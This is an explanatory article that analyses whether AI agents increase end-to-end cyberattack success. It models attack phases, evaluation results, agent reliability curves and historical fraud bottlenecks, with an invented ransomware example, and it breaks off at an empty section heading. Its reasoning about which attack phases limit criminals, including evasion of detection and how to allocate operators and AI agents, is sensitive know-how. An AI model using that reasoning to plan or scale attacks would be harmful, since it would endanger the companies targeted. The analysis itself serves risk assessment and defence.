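# The weakest-link argument about AI agents and end-to-end cyberattacks

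## What does the weakest-link argument claim?

According to the weakest-link argument, the phases of a cyberattack where AI helps least limit how much it helps attackers overall. Most serious attacks pass through several phases, such as getting into a network, spreading through it, stealing or locking data, and getting paid. AI agents (models that run commands and act on the results without a person directing each one) have become much better at some of these phases than at others. By this reasoning, even a model that is very good at finding and using software flaws may add little to the number of attacks that succeed. AI companies and government testers use versions of the argument, mostly to explain why a high test score does not by itself show that a model is dangerous.

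### One attempt, phase by phase

In an invented example, a small criminal group picks a furniture wholesaler with 300 employees as a target for ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The group checks the company's internet-facing systems and finds a remote-access server with a software flaw. It uses the flaw to make the server do something its owner never allowed (exploitation), which also gives it its first entry into the company's systems (initial access). The group installs a program that lets it come back, gets an administrator's password, and moves from the server to other machines (lateral movement) until it reaches the file store and the backups. It copies out customer records (exfiltration) so that it has a second threat to make, then destroys the backups and encrypts the files. It still has to negotiate with the company, collect the money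 and turn it into something it can spend.

Any of these steps can fail. The wholesaler may have fixed the flaw the week before. Its security software may detect the new program, or an analyst may notice a server logging in to the accounts department. The company may have offline backups, in which case it can restore its files over a weekend and ignore the ransom note. Even without backups, it may refuse to pay, or a currency exchange may freeze the money. An attempt is an end-to-end success only if it gets past all of these obstacles. One that stops at the file store may disrupt the wholesaler's business, but it earns the group nothing.

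If the group has an AI agent that never fails at exploitation, the agent will get into the server, but the backups will still be offline.

### Two standard descriptions of an attack

Security people had split attacks into phases long before AI agents existed. The best-known version is the kill chain of the US defence company Lockheed Martin, which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted from American military targeting doctrine. It has seven stages:

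1. Reconnaissance: choosing and researching the target.
2. Weaponization: packing an exploit (code that uses a flaw) together with a remote-control program.
3. Delivery: getting that package to the target, for instance by email.
4. Exploitation: triggering the code.
5. Installation: putting a lasting back door on the victim's machine.
6. Command and control: opening a channel from that machine back to the attacker.
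7. Actions on objectives: doing whatever the attacker came to do.

Hutchins and colleagues used the word "chain" because "any one deficiency will interrupt the entire process". They called a zero-day exploit, one for a flaw that has not yet been disclosed, a "fruitless" improvement if the intruder reuses tools or servers that the defenders already know how to block. The weakest-link argument is very similar, except that an AI model writes the exploit.

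The other standard description is ATT&CK, a catalogue of observed attacker behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE started in 2013. It groups behaviour by the attacker's immediate goals, which it calls "tactics". The version for company networks now has 15 tactics, including Initial Access, Credential Access, Lateral Movement, Command and Control, Exfiltration and Impact. Older accounts list 14 because MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth (hiding) and Defense Impairment (breaking the defenders' tools) in April 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

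Neither description implies that every attack goes through every phase in order. MITRE states in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that ATT&CK's tactics "are unordered and may not all occur in a single intrusion". The kill chain's stages are ordered, and Hutchins and colleagues hold that the intruder must pass each one, but they were writing about well-funded, patient intruders who carry a malicious payload into an organisation to steal sensitive information. A thief who logs in with a stolen password has nothing to weaponize and perhaps nothing to install. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it stops responding, need never enter the victim's network, yet Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) count it among seven typical attack chains in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind study. Both lists also lack a separate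 stage for collecting payment, which a ransomware group must do to succeed.

So "all the phases" has to mean all the phases of the attack chain this attacker is following, not every phase on a standard chart.

### The argument in premises

With that settled, the argument is short:

1. An attempt reaches its final aim only if every phase of its attack chain succeeds.
2. AI improves some phases much more than others.
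3. Therefore the phases that AI improves least hold down end-to-end success, however good AI becomes at the rest.

The opening premise is close to true by definition if the chain contains only what the attack needs. Past incidents also give some support to the idea that serious attacks take several different skills. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) analysed past incidents that did severe harm and found that each had required discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or stay hidden.

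The same document shows that the question is unsettled. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "High" if the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. The second option requires no other skills. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that severe incidents took three skills, unless some attackers already have the other two and lack only exploits. This is plausible for experienced groups, and for them the weakest-link argument would imply that a model could enable severe attacks by supplying exploits alone.

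There is good evidence that AI improves some phases of an attack more than others. Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, compared two OpenAI models in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Average success on separate tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation rose from 85% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra. Average success on evasion, the skill of not getting caught, rose from 51% to 52%.

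The nearest thing to a direct test of the argument's conclusion involved people using AI rather than agents working alone. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Half of the 157 participants had AI tools and half did not. For completing whole attack chains, the uplift (the improvement due to AI) was mostly too small to tell from chance, and novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. The argument predicts this pattern, but the trial supports it only weakly. Almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI, so the trial had little chance of detecting a difference there. On the easiest chain, novices' completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI. The models also dated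 from 2025 and refused some requests from half of their users.

### One attempt and the total number of successes

The conclusion above is about the odds that a single attempt succeeds. People often take it as a claim about how many attacks will succeed in the world, but that number can change even when the odds stay the same.

Suppose one ransomware attempt in 500 ends in a payment. A group that can manage 100 attempts a year should expect 0.2 payments. If AI leaves the odds unchanged but lets the group try 10,000 companies, it should expect 20. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) base their argument in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* on this effect of scale. The attacker they describe wants money and will take it from any victim, so most attempts can fail as long as each one costs almost nothing.

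Their paper is a position paper, not a measurement, and its argument depends heavily on the words "costs almost nothing", which have to be true of every phase. If a person must still negotiate each ransom, successful break-ins wait for the negotiator, and the total stops growing when the negotiator runs out of hours. A weak phase can therefore also limit the total, through its capacity rather than its failure rate.

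Making many attempts also helps an attacker much less when they want one particular victim. Attempts on different companies are roughly independent, but an alert company can learn from each attempt. Hutchins and colleagues describe an example in which an intruder tries the same organisation in December, March and June. The defenders block the delivery in December. In March the intruder brings the same exploit in new packaging, by a new route, and gets past the defences that worked in December, but a defence elsewhere in the chain holds. By June the defenders have learned enough from the earlier attempts to have protection at most stages. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that repetition is a liability for the attacker.

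### Whose weakest link?

In security writing, "weakest link" normally describes defenders. The economist Hal Varian made the idea precise in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), which distinguishes three ways a system's reliability can depend on the efforts of the people who maintain it. Reliability depends on the sum of their efforts in the "total effort" case, on the smallest effort in the "weakest link" case, and on the largest effort in the "best shot" case. Varian illustrates the weakest link with a city wall of uneven height, which protects the city only as well as its lowest point does. The usual conclusion is that defenders must guard everything because an attacker needs only one gap.

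The argument about AI turns this around. The attacker needs every phase to work, and one failed phase ends the attempt. For his best-shot case, Varian imagines several walls, of which only the highest matters. An attacker working through a chain of phases similarly faces one wall behind another. So what the AI debate calls the attacker's weakest link is, in Varian's terms, the defenders' best shot.

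Security can be only as strong as its weakest link, and AI attackers only as strong as theirs, on the same network. The furniture wholesaler may have forty machines facing the internet, and the group needs only one of them to be vulnerable, so within the phase of initial access the company is as strong as its worst machine. Across phases the defender has the advantage, because a good backup system can rescue a company whose server was unprotected. Varian notes that many real systems mix his cases.

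### Why the argument arose

The argument is prominent largely because of how people test AI models. The usual test is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained hacking exercise. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the model connects to a vulnerable server, searches for a hidden string of text, and scores if it returns the right one. These tasks are appealing largely because a computer can grade them instantly. OpenAI's set covers attacks on web applications, reverse engineering (working out how a program behaves by taking it apart), attacks on running programs, cryptography, and miscellaneous tasks. Most of this is exploitation or preparation for it.

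Such tasks leave out most of the rest of the wholesaler's story. Ghanem pointed out that they rarely check whether the model can get data out, that they run almost entirely on Linux servers although company networks are full of Windows machines, and that every machine can usually reach every other, so there is little need for reconnaissance. Hardly any include good monitoring that might catch the intruder. OpenAI also lists phishing, cover stories and adapting to an opponent as omissions. It calls strong results on its capture-the-flag tasks and two other tests "necessary but not sufficient" for its High rating.

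Cyber ranges, simulated networks on which an agent must carry out many linked steps, close part of the gap. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks and completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's ranges begin once the attacker has network access and contain no active defenders, so even this test left out some phases of an attack.

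AI is not necessarily bad at the phases that scores like these leave unmeasured. When Rodriguez and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in early 2025, it solved 6.25% of the exploitation challenges and 40% of those on operational security, a less-tested skill that includes avoiding detection. That model is long out of date and Irregular's later results show the opposite pattern, but a reader of today's scores would not have guessed that exploitation was the weaker phase in 2025.

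### Where the argument can fail

The argument can fail in how it combines the phases. If every phase must succeed, an attempt cannot succeed more often than its hardest phase does. But this limit does not show how far below it attackers now are. Where several phases are each likely to fail, improving any one of them raises the odds of the whole attempt, possibly by a lot, so the claim that this "adds little" needs numbers to support it.

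The argument can also be wrong about which phases are weak. Rodriguez and colleagues define a bottleneck as a stage that presents the attacker with significant hurdles, which they assess by the time, effort and knowledge the stage requires and by how well it scales. By that definition, whether a stage is a bottleneck depends on the attacker and the target. For example, evasion is a serious obstacle at a bank with analysts watching around the clock but hardly one at a company where nobody reads the alerts.

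The attacker may also be able to avoid the weak phase. A group whose AI agent is poor at break-ins can buy a stolen password, and one that keeps running into offline backups can look for a wholesaler without them.

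## How do the odds of the separate phases combine?

The weakest-link argument needs a rule for combining the phases to get from "AI has made exploitation much easier" to "AI has barely helped attackers". At least three rules are reasonable, and they give different results. If the odds of the phases multiply, better exploitation can bring a large gain, up to a limit. If the slowest phase sets the pace of the whole attack, the gain can be zero. If the attacker is short of working hours, the gain usually falls in between. Small examples with invented numbers show why.

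### When the odds multiply

In the product model, the chance that an attempt succeeds is the chance of the first phase, times the chance of the second given that the first succeeded, and so on to the end of the chain:

P(end-to-end success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this formula in a proposal for common danger limits across AI companies. They point out that it is the chain rule of probability, so the formula cannot be wrong, though the numbers people put into it can be.

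Suppose a ransomware group gets into 20% of the companies it tries by exploiting a flaw. Once inside, it reaches the important machines half the time. From there, it steals and encrypts the data half the time, and 20% of those victims pay. The overall success rate is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1%. If an AI agent raises the first figure to 80%, the overall rate becomes 4%, so the group collects four times as many payments from the same number of attempts, even though it is no better at getting victims to pay. Perfect exploitation would raise the rate to 5%, the maximum unless another phase improves.

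So the product model has a cap, as the weakest-link argument requires, but the gain below the cap is not small. Improving a phase multiplies the total by the same factor as it multiplies that phase, however hard the other phases are. Perfecting a phase that works with probability p multiplies the total by 1/p. If the group had already been getting into 80% of companies, perfect exploitation would have multiplied the total by only 1.25. In this model, AI exploitation adds little proportionally only if exploitation was already easy.

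The odds of the later phases do matter if we count percentage points. Going from 1% to 4% adds three points, but the same agent would have added sixty if the later phases had been certain to work. Three more points make little difference against a single chosen target, but a group that attacks a thousand companies a year gets thirty more payments.

The gain also shrinks if the attacker already had another way in. Anterola and colleagues give the formula for initial access by either phishing or exploitation, where one success is enough: 1 − (1 − p_phish)(1 − p_vuln). If each method has a 20% chance of success (an invented figure), the attacker gets in 36% of the time. Quadrupling the chance for exploitation to 80% raises this to 84%, an increase by a factor of only 2.3. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, separately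 consider the case where an attacker can try only one of the methods in each attack. In that case, a better exploit helps only the attackers who choose to use it.

### When one phase is slow

The product model gives the odds that an attempt succeeds, but not how many attempts an attacker can make. In the capacity model, each phase can handle a limited number of cases a week, and the number of attacks completed each week equals the capacity of the slowest phase.

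Suppose a group's tools can produce working exploits against 100 companies a week, its operators can carry out 10 intrusions, and its negotiators can turn 3 of those into money. The group completes 3 attacks a week. With ten times as many exploits, it still completes 3. This model supports the strong version of the weakest-link argument, in which progress on one phase changes nothing. If the group doubles its negotiating capacity instead, it completes 6. More negotiating capacity keeps helping until the group reaches 10 a week, when the operators become the bottleneck.

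The Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* applies a version of this model to real types of attack. It starts from the question of why attackers who carry out, say, 1,000 attacks of some kind each week do not carry out 2,000. The limit could be a "rate-limiting" phase, which gets steeply harder the more of it attackers do, or a reaction that grows with the number of attacks, such as a police crackdown. The analysis concludes that an advance in AI will raise the attack rate significantly if it helps with all the rate-limiting phases, it does not help defenders as much, and no important reaction of this kind is at work. The paper was written with GPT-4-class models in mind, so its forecasts of what AI can automate are out of date, but the reasoning does not depend on them.

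A companion piece, *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, adds that the bottleneck moves when automation speeds up one phase. An attacker may then be limited by a shortage of skilled staff to use stolen passwords.

The capacity model supports the weakest-link argument only where exploitation is not the bottleneck, and sometimes it seems to be. A security expert on the Golden Gate Institute's panel described what happens when a cheap new exploit appears. Ransomware groups all use it immediately, scan the internet for vulnerable organisations, and run out of victims within a couple of weeks, so attacks spike and then drop off. If negotiators had already been the bottleneck, attacks should not have spiked. This is one expert's recollection, not a count of attacks, but it suggests that at least some groups have spare capacity in the later phases and are waiting for ways in.

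The model also treats the capacities as fixed. Three negotiations a week reflects how many negotiators the group has, but the group can hire more or retrain the people who used to write exploits. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) observes that most parts of the kill chain have needed skilled human operators, and warns that AI able to replace them could remove this shared bottleneck and produce far more attacks. If the same few people do everything, automating exploitation frees them to work on the other phases, and all the capacities rise together.

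Even with fixed capacities, counting attacks can miss a gain for the attackers. A group that has access to a thousand companies but time to attack only three can pick the three richest.

### When hours are the limit

If staff can move between phases, the thing to count is total labour. The standard tool is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 to work out how much faster a program runs when engineers speed up one part of it. If that part takes a share f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

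1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

For an attacker, f is the share of labour that goes into exploitation, and the factor is how many times more attempts the same people can make. Suppose exploitation takes 30% of the labour. If AI did all of that work, the group could make 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as many attempts. To make ten times as many, it would need AI to do 90% of its total work.

The share f is easy to get wrong because it has to include the work that goes into failed attempts. If each phase takes ten hours, the ransomware group with odds of 20%, 50%, 50% and 20% spends 1,000 hours on exploitation in 100 attempts. It then spends 200 hours moving through the 20 networks it gets into, 100 hours stealing and encrypting data at 10 companies, and 50 hours negotiating with 5, one of which pays. Exploitation takes 74% of the 1,350 hours, so eliminating that work would cut the labour per payment to 350 hours,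 nearly a fourfold gain. In the one attack that succeeds, exploitation takes only 10 of the 40 hours, which would suggest a gain of only 1.33 times. Estimates based on successful attacks therefore tend to understate the early phases' share of the labour.

Labour also has an effect in the other direction, because an attempt that fails at the first phase has used ten hours and one that fails at the last has used forty. Suppose the agent raises the success rate of exploitation from 20% to 80% but still needs ten hours of human help each time. The group now gets 4 payments from 100 attempts, but it spends 2,400 hours because many more attempts reach the later phases. That is 600 hours per payment, 2.25 times better than before. If the group instead raises the share of victims who pay from 20% to 80%, it gets the same 4 payments for the original 1,350 hours, which is four times better. The two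 improvements are equal in the product model, but when labour is counted, a weak final phase is worse than an equally weak first one. This supports the weakest-link argument, though less so as AI takes over the middle of the chain, because a late failure then wastes mostly computing time.

### Attacks as O-ring production

Economists have studied chains like this for decades. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named his model after the seals whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, a machine with thousands of other components. Leaving out capital, his production function is

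output = n × B × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where n is the number of tasks, B is output per worker if nobody makes a mistake, and each q is the share of the product's value that is expected to survive one worker's task. This is the product model with one extra freedom. A q of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, or a certain loss of 5% of its value. Some attacks need that freedom: a group that fails to encrypt a company's files but has stolen copies can still threaten to publish them, for perhaps a smaller sum.

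In Kremer's model, being good at one task makes it more valuable to be good at the others. Applied to attackers, this means that better exploits help most when a group is already good at everything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group's exploitation success rate rises from 20% to 80%. Its chance of completing the whole attack rises by 3 percentage points if it completes the later phases 5% of the time, and by 30 points if it completes them half the time. Kremer concludes that firms will hire workers of similar skill to work together. By the same reasoning, the best exploits would end up with the best operators, since those groups can pay most for them.

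Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within a single chain, so two mediocre chefs can't do the work of one good chef. Firms can still run the whole process as many times as they like, just as an attacker can make many attempts in a campaign. Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* adds foolproof work to the model, in which two mediocre workers accomplish as much as one excellent worker. An attack contains both foolproof work and Kremer's O-ring work. Scanning for vulnerable servers is close to foolproof, because a miss does the attacker little harm and the next server may be open. A mediocre agent can therefore make up for its mistakes through volume. It can't do so when moving through a network that somebody is watching, which is O-ring work.

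Kremer shows that when production happens in stages, the most skilled workers should take the last ones, where a mistake destroys more finished work. His example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he did the face and hands. By the same logic, an attacker with one good operator and a cheap AI agent should give the agent the early phases and save the operator for the last ones.

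The 5% cap in the product model assumes that the later phases stay as they were. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies what happens when a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks and the worker spreads the same hours over the rest. Automating one task then changes the return to automating the others. Suppose AI raises the success rate of exploitation to 80%, and the group uses the hours this frees to prepare its ransom negotiations better, so that 30% of victims pay instead of 20%. The overall success rate is then 6%, more than the 5% that perfect exploitation alone would give. The paper is purely theoretical and concerns legitimate work, so it gives no reason to think the effect is large for criminals, but it does show that the assumption of unchanged later phases needs checking.

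### Long chains of small steps

Each phase is itself a chain of steps, and an agent can fail at any of them. An attack on AISI's simulated corporate network, for example, has 32 steps. If an agent has a 95% chance of completing each step, and one failure ends the attempt, it finishes the chain 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 72% of the time. It needs 97.9% per step to finish half the time.

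Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around and ask how long a chain an agent can complete. If every step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

When s is one half, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time can complete about 13 steps. At 99% it can complete 69, and at 99.9% about 690. When accuracy is already high, gains that look small on a test of single steps multiply the length of the chains an agent can finish. This poses a problem for the weakest-link argument, because a general improvement in reliability improves every phase at once.

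The formula assumes that the steps are independent, equally hard and impossible to correct. Sinha and colleagues then tested how real models behave on a simple task that required no planning or knowledge. They gave each model a list that matched words to numbers, named one or more words per turn, and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time, yet even the best model that didn't reason before answering fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also declined. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, and the models then made more mistakes of their own. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not have this problem, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode could complete more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Current agents reason in this way, so the effect is probably minor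 for them, though adding up numbers is very different from working through an unfamiliar network.

As a chain of steps gets longer, an agent's success rate may fall smoothly or drop suddenly. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which covers 10,664 agent runs, geometric decay (losing the same fraction of successes with each added step) best described 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success dropped sharply at a threshold, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to some critical length. Tests on short chains would not reveal such a drop.

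### When a second try helps

Most agents can notice that something went wrong and try again, which in theory greatly raises their chance of completing every step. If each step has a 5% chance of failing and the agent gets one independent retry per step, the chance of failing both tries is 0.25%. Over 32 steps, the retries raise the agent's success rate from 19% to 92%.

The important word is "independent". The table uses invented failure patterns to show how quickly the benefit shrinks.

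| 32 steps, 95% success on a first try | Finishes the chain |
|---|---|
| No retries | 19% |
| One independent retry per step | 92% |
| One failure in five is irreversible | 68% |
| The agent notices only half its failures | 43% |
| Three failures in five have a cause that repeats | 37% |

An agent cannot undo some actions. It may crash the server it was trying to enter, or lock an account by guessing passwords. Worst of all, it may set off an alert, and the chance of that can grow with every hour it spends inside the network. An agent also won't retry a step it believes has worked. If it copies an empty file and records the theft as done, the mistake may surface twenty steps later or never.

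Repeated causes of failure lower the odds most in the table, and there is evidence that they are common. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, has had agents attempt the same tasks several times. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that 83% of these sets of runs were unanimous, meaning that the agent succeeded every time or failed every time. If the runs had been independent, about 60% would have been unanimous. An agent that fails a task once will often fail it again for the same reason, such as a gap in its knowledge or a bad habit. These were repeats of whole tasks, most of them not attacks, so the figure does not apply directly to retries of single steps, but it does make the 92% look very optimistic.

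A group can make its attempts less alike, and so more useful, by having a person review the failures or by handing them to a different model. This costs money and sometimes takes time, so the capacity and cost models apply again.

### When successes come together

Correlation between tries at the same step hurts the attacker, but correlation between different phases of one attempt usually helps.

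Suppose half of all companies are careless and half are careful. Each of four attack phases works 80% of the time at the careless companies and 20% at the careful ones, so every phase has an average success rate of 50%. Multiplying the averages gives a 6% chance that the whole attack succeeds. But an attack succeeds 41% of the time at careless companies and almost never at careful ones, so the true average is 21%. Success in one phase makes success in the others more likely, because a company that patches slowly probably also ignores its alerts.

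The chain rule still holds here, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier phases. An attacker who has already got in is more likely to be dealing with a careless company, so the later odds are better than 50%. But people who estimate phases one at a time tend to supply the averages. Anterola and colleagues state that their model neglects correlation between stages. Murray and colleagues raise a related problem with phases that an attacker goes through more than once. An intruder who has found one way to move between machines can often use it again, so the second move is more likely to work than the first. They therefore ask experts for a single probability that covers every use of a tactic, and acknowledge that this gives up some accuracy to keep the questions simple.

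The same bundling reduces the gain from better exploitation. In the first illustration, the group got into 20 companies in 100 and one of them paid. A better agent got into 60 more, and the product model gave four payments in total, assuming the later phases worked as often at the 60 as at the original 20. More likely, the 60 are companies that patch promptly, and such companies probably have better backups too. If the later phases work at only 1% of them instead of 5%, the total is 1.6 payments, a gain of 60% instead of a fourfold one. This seems a better defence of the weakest-link argument than the usual one, but it depends on how strongly good patching correlates with good backups and monitoring, which researchers could measure.

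Correlation between attempts on different companies also affects how successes are distributed. A group that tries 100 companies with a 1% chance at each should expect one success on average, however the attempts are related. If the attempts are independent, the group has a 63% chance of at least one success. If they all depend on the same flaw in the same product, the group may have a 99% chance of no successes and a 1% chance of 100. With the same average, defenders could therefore face either a steady nuisance or a rare disaster.

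### Does an agent have a half-life?

These calculations require a success rate for each phase or step, which nobody has for most attacks. A shortcut is to predict success from the total length of the work. METR's researchers time people on each task, then find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, which they call the agent's 50% time horizon.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a very simple explanation for the way success falls off with length. According to Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, METR's results fit an agent that has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, where a minute means a minute of human working time. Like a radioactive atom, the agent then has a half-life. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

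S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that finishes one day's work half the time finishes two days' work a quarter of the time. Ord took this pattern's good fit to the data as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

In this model, a phase of a cyberattack can be a weak link only by being long. For example, an agent with a half-life of 10 hours would complete a 20-hour attack 25% of the time. If the attacker obtained a ready-made exploit, removing 6 hours of work, the success rate would rise to 38%, but removing 6 hours from any other phase would have the same effect. The weakest-link argument instead depends on an agent's failures being concentrated in particular kinds of work.

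The constant-failure-rate model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third as long as its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the data Ord used, the measured 80% and 50% horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which he considered close enough given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR study behind the data, reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons across AI models. Agents were less dependable on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies. People also departed from the prediction, succeeding at more than 20% of 12-hour tasks instead of about 6%.

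In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a reanalysis that used a more flexible curve, which in terms of the 50% horizon is

S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, with every model below 1, and were about 0.37 for people. In the illustration of an agent with a 10-hour horizon, a k of 0.6 instead of 1 raises the chance of completing a 40-hour attack from 6% to 20%, and lowers the chance of completing a one-hour phase from 93% to 84%.

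Zhao showed in November 2026 that this conclusion does not follow either, a difficulty Ord had already mentioned in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, but the rate is higher for some tasks than for others. The agent then fails nearly all the hard long tasks, so its successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy ones. The average curve flattens just as it would if the agent became more reliable as it got further into a task. Zhao proved that the kind of curve METR fits is always consistent with a failure rate that rises within each task.

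Repeated runs of the same task can help to separate the two explanations, since they show how much the tasks differ from one another. Zhao used them and found no evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data set, the evidence pointed to a rising rate, under assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. In the newer data set, the result depends on how METR arrived at the human times, and it disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that people were timed on. Even a rising rate could mean either that errors build up during a task or that long tasks are harder for agents than their length in human hours suggests. Zhao argues that separating these would take experiments on the same task at several lengths.

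Anyone estimating the odds of an attack has reason to avoid extrapolating far from the 50% horizon. Ord notes that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. METR's tasks also involve no other agents and few limits on resources, so none of these curves accounts for a defender who responds.

There is weak evidence that an agent's chance of success depends on more than a task's length. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (2025), Cozmin Ududec of AISI modelled the chance of completing a long task as a product of conditional probabilities, one for each necessary step. This accounted for similarities between some AI models' results that METR's own fit had left unexplained. It did not account for why results are also correlated within groups of tasks. Ududec is not sure why they are. METR's choice of tasks may be responsible, or agents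 may be better at some kinds of work than its length would suggest and worse at others, as the weakest-link argument assumes.

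## Which phases hold attacks back, and how has this been measured?

Researchers have measured bottlenecks for only a few kinds of attack, and their results differ. Studies of spam and bank fraud from around 2011 found that the criminals' hardest problem was getting hold of the money. When Google DeepMind asked experts what it would take to repeat some of the most damaging past intrusions, preparing the attack tools was usually the largest cost. Both results can be right because the attacks are so different. But the researchers also defined "bottleneck" differently, and under some of their definitions, a bottleneck does little to limit how much AI can help.

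### The banks behind spam

Like an intrusion, spam only pays if several phases work. The spammer has to send the email, keep a website running, take the customer's payment and ship the goods. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced this business from the email to the delivery of the goods. From August to October 2010, the researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam. They visited the sites, picked out those selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, and grouped these by the organisation behind them. Then they placed more than 100 orders. Card records for 76 purchases showed that 13 banks had handled the payments, and the researchers estimated that three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam.

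A phase could depend heavily on a few suppliers without being a bottleneck if those suppliers were easy to replace. A single Russian registrar (a company that sells domain names) had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains, but a spammer who lost it could buy a new name from one of about 900 others for under a dollar. Web hosting was even easier to replace. Banks were harder to replace because opening a new merchant account took days or weeks of checks, and few banks would knowingly accept this kind of customer. Levchenko and colleagues therefore compared the phases by the cost of replacing a lost supplier, plus the sales lost in the meantime. They couldn't put exact figures on these costs, but the differences were large enough to identify the banks as the bottleneck.

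They kept ordering for another four months. Many of the shops still used the same bank, and most of those that had switched had gone to another bank already on the list. Only one new bank appeared. This suggests that alternatives were scarce, though the study did not test what would happen if an account were closed.

The banks were a bottleneck in the sense that defenders could stop the most spam with a single intervention there. But the banks didn't necessarily limit the amount of spam, and the weakest-link argument depends on a phase that can't keep up when the others improve. A bank that can process a thousand card payments can probably process two thousand, so if AI had doubled the number of customers who clicked and bought, the same three banks could have handled the payments.

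### The shortage of money mules

Cashing out seems to have been the phase that held back bank fraud. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011), by the Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, starts from an American rule that makes banks refund consumers when a thief empties their accounts. If a password were enough to send money away for good, any customer could move her savings to another account she controlled, report a theft and collect the refund. Banks therefore have to be able to reverse transfers that need only a password, so a thief who has the password can get into the account but can't keep the money.

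Thieves got around this with money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on by a method the bank can't reverse. Many mules believed they had found work-from-home jobs. In the paper's example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The mule has then lost the $8,100 that went to the thief.

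A money mule was usually good for only one transfer, according to the journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 of them. Investigators who watched one network of hijacked computers for ten days found 8,310 stolen banking passwords, a rate of about 300,000 a year. Using them all would have required about 300,000 mules a year. Florêncio and Herley also cite an estimate by the technology company Cisco that stolen credentials might exceed mule capacity by as much as 10,000 to 1. At anything near that ratio, a tool that stole ten times as many passwords would have added almost nothing to the thieves' income.

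They also cited prices as support. Sellers offered stolen credentials for at most about 5% of the money in the accounts, which makes little sense if emptying an account is easy. This evidence is weaker than the arithmetic, as they partly acknowledge. Nobody had published an observation of a completed sale on these markets, and many of the credentials for sale may have been fake or already used.

It is also uncertain whether mules were the tightest limit. In an earlier paper, *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), the same researchers had named mule recruitment as the bottleneck, but by 2011 they thought the banks' own fraud detection was another good candidate. According to *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012), Krebs disputed a different part of their account, objecting that the main victims were small and medium-sized businesses, which are liable for their losses. His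 objection bears more on who pays for the fraud than on what limits it. In five thefts from organisations that Krebs had documented, banks blocked or reversed between about two thirds and all of the money.

Florêncio and Herley limited their claims to American consumers' accounts. The furniture wholesaler's attackers would not need mules in the same way, because ransomware victims send the money themselves, often in cryptocurrency, but the attackers would still have to get the wholesaler to agree to pay.

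### Google DeepMind's cost collapse argument

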